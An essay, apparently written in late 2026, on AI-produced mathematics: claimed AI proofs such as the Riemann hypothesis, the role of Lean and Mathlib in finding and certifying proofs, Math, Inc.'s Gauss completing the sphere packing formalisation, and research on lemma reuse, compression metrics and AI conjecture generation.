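OpenAI published hundreds of results at once in October. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Xena counts 722 papers, Williams 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine 377 results. Quanta reports that most of the 377 came from a single prompt. If so, people did little to find the proofs beyond choosing the questions.

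The release is also the best large-scale evidence that a model can do new mathematics without a Lean proof. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, and some of the code in the others seems to have been unfinished. The model therefore probably didn't find the proofs in Lean, since complete Lean proofs would then have existed from the start. It may still have tested individual steps in Lean.

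All three retracted papers were among the nearly 400 without Lean code. That is a low retraction rate, but other errors may still come to light.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A person can describe the mathematical idea behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though the proof looks like the strongest case for discovery in Lean because Alpöge published it only as Lean code. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the idea descends from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d can vanish m times over at no more than d/m points. One can therefore show that a curve has few points by constructing a polynomial with small d and large m.

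Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing m times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, a tool for moving between different families of symmetric functions. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. According to Torres, Quanta describes months of repeated work in which an expert guided Claude, rather than a single prompt.

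A prose draft also exists. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it is about 60,000 pages long and that the figure in Alpöge's announcement, more than 250,000, was a joke. The public record doesn't show whether Claude wrote the prose or the Lean first, or whether Lean's error messages changed the argument.

Mathlib's contribution is clearer for this result than for the others. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that the code depends directly only on Mathlib and proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. That made it possible to certify the theorem within a day. But the code has 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and is about seven times as long as Mathlib. So Claude had to write most of the formal theory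 that the proof needed, even allowing for Alpöge's guess that much of the code is unnecessary.

### The 2026 results compared

Two more results followed within days of the Riemann hypothesis. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, both with Lean versions. A day later OpenAI completed a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. In October it had published the faster method that achieves this count.

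In the table, "not disclosed" means that the published accounts leave the question open.

| Result | Month in 2026 | Who | Where the AI found the proof | Lean version | Imports Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Erdős statements | May | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus | Lean, with informal planning | Made during the search | Yes |
| Unit distance conjecture | May | OpenAI | Probably prose | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
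| Jacobian conjecture, three dimensions | July | Alpöge with Claude | Not disclosed (an explicit formula) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Ten open problems | August | OpenAI | Probably prose | Made before release, with staff help | Not disclosed |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | September | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Released with the prose | Not disclosed |
| 722 papers | October | OpenAI | Probably prose for many | Released with about 45%, some incomplete | Not disclosed |
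| Riemann hypothesis | November | Alpöge with Claude | Not disclosed | The only published form | Yes |
| VP ≠ VNP | November | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Not disclosed | Released with the proofs | Not disclosed |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | October–November | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Covers the exponent | Not disclosed |

Some of the last column would be easy to fill in. OpenAI's October code, for instance, is public, and each Lean file lists its imports at the top. The fourth column would be harder, because only the companies and mathematicians involved know how they found the proofs.

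### Formal training or general reasoning

The table offers little evidence that AI went beyond human mathematics mainly by training on formal proofs. The most famous results came from general-purpose models. Only one system in the table, AlphaProof Nexus, has a component trained on formal proofs, AlphaProof. A basic version without AlphaProof solved the same nine statements as the full system, and AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none.

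General models have also overtaken specialised ones at writing Lean. *Eureka* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with openly available weights, proved 670 of 672 Putnam competition problems in Lean without any training for the task, at a cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. AlphaProof had reached 56% on Putnam problems using 500 TPU-days for each. All these problems have human solutions, so the result is evidence of skill in Lean but not of new mathematics.

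But a general-purpose model may have learned a lot from Lean. A model that can prove 670 Putnam problems in Lean must have seen a good deal of Lean code, and much of the available code comes from Mathlib or imports it. Its developers may also have rewarded it for proofs that Lean accepted. If that training made it better at reasoning in prose, much as Szegedy predicted, Mathlib contributed to results whose proofs never cite it. Companies rarely publish enough about training to test this.

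Feedback from Lean may also matter more during the search than the table suggests. The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus depended on Lean's error messages, and nobody reported running the same Gemini model on the nine statements in prose alone. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that unfinished proofs often relied on theorems the system had invented and attributed to the literature. Lean would not accept these proofs as finished, whereas a human reader would have had to catch the invented theorems in a prose proof.

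On balance, the evidence suggests that new ideas come mainly from general reasoning. Lean's clearest contribution is to certify the results, and Mathlib makes that much easier by supplying definitions that people already trust.

### Disclosures and experiments that would settle it

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Terence Tao said that announcements of AI results usually leave out the failed attempts, the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI, in its August release, claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems but did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

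Some mathematicians say more about what the AI did. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger's solution of Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem about matrices. They credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting one important lead, and say they developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves.

To measure Mathlib's contribution, companies would need to add three facts to Tao's list. They could publish the date of the first Lean file, which would show whether it came before or after the prose argument. They could also report any errors Lean found that changed the argument, and disclose how much Lean code was in the model's training data and whether training rewarded Lean proofs.

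A controlled experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would give one model the same open conjectures twice. The first time, it would work with Lean and Mathlib from the start. The second time, it would work only in prose, then get a separate budget to translate any finished proof into Lean, so that translation didn't use up its search budget. If the model solved more conjectures with Lean from the start, formal checking would be helping it find proofs as well as confirm them. Testing the effect of training would require two versions of a model that differed only in whether developers had trained them on Lean, which probably only an AI company could afford.

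Adamczewski's 492 conjectures would suit the first experiment better than the 68 harder ones. With only two successes out of 68, chance could hide almost any difference between search conditions. With a success rate near 30% on 492 conjectures, a difference of about six percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance, and at $50 per conjecture each condition would cost at most $24,600. However, these conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so we would learn little from the experiment about subjects like algebraic geometry, where a proof may first need thousands of definitions.

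## Can new mathematics written by AI be built on?

AI systems readily build on what people have written. Claude's agents drew on Mathlib and on Buzzard's project when they proved Fermat's Last Theorem. There is less evidence of anyone building on what AI systems write. A mathematician who wants to reuse a result needs definitions that suit other theorems and lemmas general enough to cite, and Lean doesn't check for either. In the best-documented attempt to reuse a large AI-written proof, the team eventually discarded the code.

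### A proof in eight dimensions

The sphere packing problem is to find how densely identical spheres can fill space. In eight dimensions, the densest arrangement centres the spheres on a regular grid of points called the E8 lattice and fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no arrangement is denser, and received a Fields Medal in 2022. Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, began formalising the proof with Viazovska in early 2024, hoping to learn the mathematics from the person who discovered it.

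The proof relies on a theorem of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Take a well-behaved function f that is not zero everywhere and is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin. Suppose also that its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then no packing can be denser than

```
f(0) / f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius 1/2)
```

Viazovska found a "magic" function for which this bound is exactly π⁴/384.

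Contributors wrote Lean definitions of a packing and its density, and developed much of the theory of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions used to construct the magic function. Mathlib had a theorem about integrals around rectangles in the complex plane but little for other shapes, so they defined the magic function using paths with right-angled corners. For two inequalities at the end of the proof, they replaced Viazovska's argument with a more algebraic one by Seewoo Lee, which looked easier to formalise. Some of their work is now in Mathlib.

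Hariharan opened the project to the public in June 2025 (*Announcements*, 2025), and the team welcomed help from AI. The researcher Cameron Freer developed Lean tools for Claude and then submitted 36 pull requests, 16 of which the team had merged by March 2026.

### How Math, Inc. finished it

Math, Inc. is a start-up that wants to turn papers and books into Lean code automatically. Scientific American reports that the company contacted the Sphere Packing Project team in the autumn of 2025. According to the project's maintainers, the company's system, Gauss, had already filled 30 gaps in their code, including an integral they had struggled with for months. Math, Inc. contributed some of these proofs and then stopped communicating.

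On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, but Han replied that Gauss had already finished it.

Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days. A later pass cut it to 60,000. The team checked that Gauss had not changed their definitions, had used only Lean's standard axioms and had not exploited any programming tricks. The proof was valid. One of the co-authors works at Math, Inc.

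Math, Inc.'s own account, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), calls the result a historic achievement but also credits the team's definitions and detailed plan. It cites the team's estimate that dimension 8 would have taken six more months without Gauss. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, starting from the original paper. The code for both proofs peaked at 500,000 lines, and Gauss reduced it to about 200,000. Math, Inc. acknowledged that organising and maintaining such code is harder than producing it, and promised to help keep this code usable. *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) likewise describes Gauss as assisting the team.

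This wasn't the help the volunteers had wanted, because they aimed to understand the argument better and to build theory that others could use. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) calls the formal proof on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The volunteers worried that the company would declare the project finished, leaving nobody with a reason to improve the code. Matthew Ballard called what had happened a "drive-by proving". But Math, Inc. agreed to share the credit and help with the revision, and in March Avigad was cautiously optimistic.

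### Why the team discarded the code

Hariharan and colleagues found it harder to shorten Gauss's code than Gauss had found it to write the proof. The code had several faults that make a library hard to build on:

- Gauss introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them. A person would usually have written the expression directly into the proof.
- It repeated the same steps in different places instead of turning them into a lemma.
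- Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, which makes them slow to compile and hard to repair.
- Other proofs were of trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, or of special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

In March the maintainers planned to shorten and generalise the code and merge it into their project. By October they had given up on that plan. Avigad and colleagues report that cleaning up the code for dimension 8 was more trouble than it was worth, so the team discarded it and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

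In an August 2026 talk, Hariharan distinguished verification from what he called canonisation, giving a result a lasting form that others can use. Gauss had verified the theorem, but the team still had to canonise it. The same distinction appears in the headline of Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026). Hariharan ended his talk with the prospect of automating canonisation too.

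Avigad and colleagues conclude that Math, Inc. demonstrated its technology but otherwise "contributed nothing to mathematics". That seems too harsh. Its AI system, Gauss, also proved a general theorem about spaces of modular forms that the team had planned but didn't need for sphere packing. And Gauss completed the sphere packing proof without changing the team's definitions, which showed that those definitions were good enough to reach the main theorem.

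The case is good evidence that a valid proof can be nearly useless to build on. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do when someone asks for reusable code, because Math, Inc. had set out to finish a theorem and general-purpose models became much better at writing Lean during 2026. The team used AI for the rewrite, which suggests that they objected to this particular code and how it came about rather than to AI-written code in general.

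### AI-written work that others have used

The two AI results that Avigad and colleagues praised, on the unit distance conjecture and the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, contained something new to mathematicians, who could learn from the arguments and build on them. They don't need a Lean library to do this, because a mathematician who understands an idea can use it in a new proof without importing any code.

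Mathematicians have found OpenAI's October release harder to use. Avigad and colleagues think it contains astonishing and important mathematics, but describe most of the written proofs as impenetrable. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further and call the release industrial pollution. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem only after others have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. DeMillo and Lipton think posting hundreds of results at once overwhelms the limited attention this process needs.

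Their argument explains why readable results spread faster, but the unit distance proof shows that AI-written mathematics can get through this process. The argument also applies mainly to human readers, since an AI agent can cite a formal theorem even if nobody understands its proof.

The packages that depend on Tau Ceti, the library that AI systems write and review, give a better idea of whether AI-written Lean code is reusable. Apart from packages by Tau Ceti's organisers and Lean's developers, Reservoir lists five:

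- Lean Pool, the archive of finished projects.
- EpsilonEridani, another AI-written library, which also builds on a physics library.
- A formalisation of the theory of several complex variables.
- LeanBridge, which links Lean to a large online database of number theory.
- SphereCeti, which Hariharan published.

Reservoir gives only a name for *SphereCeti*, so it may or may not be the new sphere packing proof. But LeanBridge is by Chris Birkbeck, another maintainer of the sphere packing project. So two maintainers of the project that discarded Gauss's code have chosen to depend on a different AI-written library. That library's reviewers check for the kinds of faults found in Gauss's code, such as duplicated results and needlessly special cases.

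These listings show that a package imports Tau Ceti but not how much of it the package uses. The clearest case of heavy use is the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's agents proved. Its formal statement depends on thousands of lines of Tau Ceti's definitions. Axiom also offers its version of the Stacks Project for import into new proofs, but people have had little time to try it.

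### Whether provers reuse their own lemmas

An AI system can also build on its own earlier work. In *LEGO-Prover* (2023), Wang, Xin and colleagues describe a system that stores the lemmas it proves and looks them up when it attempts a new problem. It worked in Isabelle on school competition problems and accumulated more than 20,000 lemmas. In the researchers' own comparison, adding new lemmas to the system's library raised its success rate from 47.1% to 50.4%.

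To check whether this improvement came from reuse, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, a system that stores Python functions instead of lemmas. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), they reported that both systems reused what they had stored extremely rarely. Their experiments suggested that the gains came mostly from repeated attempts and correcting mistakes. In a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), they found no direct reuse of the learned lemmas, and evidence that the system wasn't adapting them for new proofs either. When they gave a simpler method the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared.

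So a growing store of lemmas doesn't prove that a system is building on its own work. But competition problems may be a poor place to look for reuse, since they have little in common beyond elementary facts that Isabelle's libraries already contain.

The agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a more encouraging case because it uses nearly all of the theorems they proved along the way. However, they created most of these by splitting a larger goal into parts, so nearly every theorem had one planned use from the start. It isn't clear how many were used more than once.

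In a fair test, researchers would give two copies of a prover the same computing budget on a series of related problems, but let only one copy keep its lemmas. They could then count how many problems each copy solves and how many later proofs cite each stored lemma.

### Written length and expanded length

Reuse also makes a definition worthwhile. Suppose an expression has ten symbols and appears ten times in a library. Writing it out each time takes 100 symbols. Giving it a one-symbol name takes 21, with 11 for the definition and ten for the uses. If the expression appears only once, the definition makes the library longer, with 12 symbols instead of ten, which is the problem with Gauss's small definitions.

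Definitions save much more when they build on one another. Here are 20 definitions, each of which uses the previous one twice:

```
d1  := x x
d2  := d1 d1
d3  := d2 d2
…
d20 := d19 d19
```

The right-hand sides contain 40 symbols in total. Expanding `d20` gives two copies of `d19`, then four of `d18`, and eventually 2²⁰ (1,048,576) copies of x. *Compression is all you need* uses "wrapped length" for an item's length as written and "unwrapped length" for its length once every reference is expanded. `d20` has a wrapped length of 2 and an unwrapped length of 1,048,576.

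The researchers measured both lengths for items in Mathlib. For the first, they counted tokens in the source code. For the second, they repeatedly replaced each item with everything its statement and proof refer to, until only the basic items of Lean's core library remained. They also recorded each item's depth, the longest chain of references from it down to those basic items. `d20` would have a depth of 20.

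Mathlib resembled the 20 definitions. Its deepest items were about 300 levels deep, and the typical expanded length roughly doubled with each level, but the typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens at every depth. One theorem about vector bundles is seven tokens long as written and about 10⁴⁸ symbols long when expanded. The item with the longest expansion, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

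### Which mathematics compresses

The researchers compare two simple models to interpret these figures. In the first, order doesn't matter, as in counting with strokes. Writing 999,999 this way takes 999,999 strokes. Naming 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 with five extra symbols greatly shortens every large number. Any number below a million then takes at most 54 symbols, because nobody needs more than nine of each kind.

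In the second model, order matters, as it does in words made of the letters a and b. There are over a million such 20-letter words, and the number doubles with every extra letter. Short names for common fragments shorten some words, but not most. The researchers prove that if the number of names of each length grows only polynomially, there are always some words that the names shorten by at most a fixed factor.

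Mathlib fits the first model much better than the second, even though the order of symbols matters in a formal proof, which might suggest otherwise. With so few names, the second model would have almost no names built from other names, whereas Mathlib's references go about 300 levels deep. A version of the second model with vastly more names allows deep nesting, but it predicts that definitions get longer with depth, and Mathlib's hardly do.

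The researchers infer that the mathematics people value is a thin, highly compressible part of all valid mathematics. They argue that most of the rest has no good shortcuts. For example, it's easy to write down a large logical formula that no choice of true and false values satisfies, but few mathematicians would want a library of theorems that each state this about one formula. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, proving it for a typical formula takes nearly as much work as checking every choice, and no definition makes the proof much shorter.

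This is a plausible account of why mathematicians define things, but the measurements don't test it very directly. Any library in which items repeatedly use several earlier ones will show exponential growth, whether or not people care about its theorems. Some of the growth also comes from Lean's tactics. `simp` counts as one token of written length, but the expanded length includes everything it generates. A useful comparison would be the same measurements on AI-written code, such as the Fermat proof.

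Allowing only definition-like items as names produced little compression, which complicates the idea that a library's power lies mostly in its definitions. Lemmas and theorems seem to provide much of the compression, since citing one replaces its whole proof.

The researchers propose two scores that might help an AI system choose what to work on. The first is expanded length divided by written length, which is high where definitions shorten the text a lot. For `d20`, it is 524,288. The second is the written length of a theorem's proof divided by that of its statement. It is high for theorems like Fermat's Last Theorem, which have short statements and long proofs.

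The researchers acknowledge that the first score could push a system towards abstraction for its own sake, and that the second gives huge values to logical curiosities, such as the claim that a formal system has no contradiction shorter than some astronomically large number of symbols. If that score uses proofs as they stand, an AI system could also raise it by writing longer proofs, and Gauss's code would have scored better before it was cleaned up than after.

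The researchers therefore suggest combining the scores with PageRank, so that an item also scores higher if it supports other high-scoring items. It is an open question whether this would guide an AI system well. The scores also require definitions that already exist, and it is unclear how a system could come up with new ones quickly enough to explore with them.

### Programs that propose conjectures

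Several AI systems choose their own theorems, mostly for practice. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Minimo, which starts with only the axioms of a subject and an untrained neural network. The network proposes statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results, aiming for statements that are hard for it but still provable. In propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, Minimo learned to propose harder true statements and to prove them. It used no human proofs, but the subjects were elementary and it invented no new concepts.

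The Self-play Theorem Prover applies a similar idea to a language model that already knows some mathematics. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma explain in *STP* (2025) that the model alternates between writing new statements related to known theorems and trying to prove them, with Lean checking the proofs. To learn to write better conjectures, the model trains on the statements it could only just prove, so the problems get harder as it gets better at proving. After training, the system had proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, a large collection of competition-style problems. The previous best, from a method without new conjectures, was 13.2%.

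These conjectures were useful for training, but a barely provable statement isn't necessarily worth keeping. It could be a long, arbitrary inequality. The usual test for generated conjectures is modest. For example, *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 Mathlib files, and 3,776 of them were new, well-formed and too hard for a standard proof tactic. A Mathlib reviewer would also ask whether anybody needs the result.

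Inventing concepts is harder to reward, because a definition can't be true or false. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues let a program build new concepts from old ones, state conjectures about them and try to prove those conjectures. A language model wrote and gradually improved the formula that decided which concepts were interesting enough to pursue. With the improved formulas, the program found more of the known concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than it did with fixed, hand-written ones. This shows that a program can learn to find concepts that people already value, but not whether it would recognise a valuable concept that people had missed.

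### Whether any AI-made definition has caught on

No definition invented by a modern AI system seems to have become standard among mathematicians. The closest precedent dates from the late 1990s, when Simon Colton's program HR proposed the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. These numbers remain a minor topic. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists them under the name Colton gave them, but he learned afterwards that two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990.

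The AI-written definitions that people now import, such as those in Tau Ceti, mostly describe existing concepts. Writing them well still takes judgment, but mathematicians had already decided that the concepts were worth defining.

In a February 2026 discussion that Buzzard started about an AI-written copy of Mathlib, Justin Asher suggested that AI hadn't yet proved any large conjectures because developers cared more about individual proofs than about building theories. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since weakened that explanation. Claude wrote most of the formal theory the proof needed, but nobody knows yet how much of it will be useful elsewhere. The proof was two weeks old in early December, and mathematicians often take years to settle on the right definitions for a new idea.

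AI could speed up that process even if people make the final choice. Birkbeck suggested in the same discussion that an AI-written library could serve as a beta version of Mathlib. AI systems would quickly develop the consequences of a proposed definition, so Mathlib's contributors could see whether it worked well before adopting it. Contributors now often discover that a definition is awkward only after writing many theorems that depend on it.
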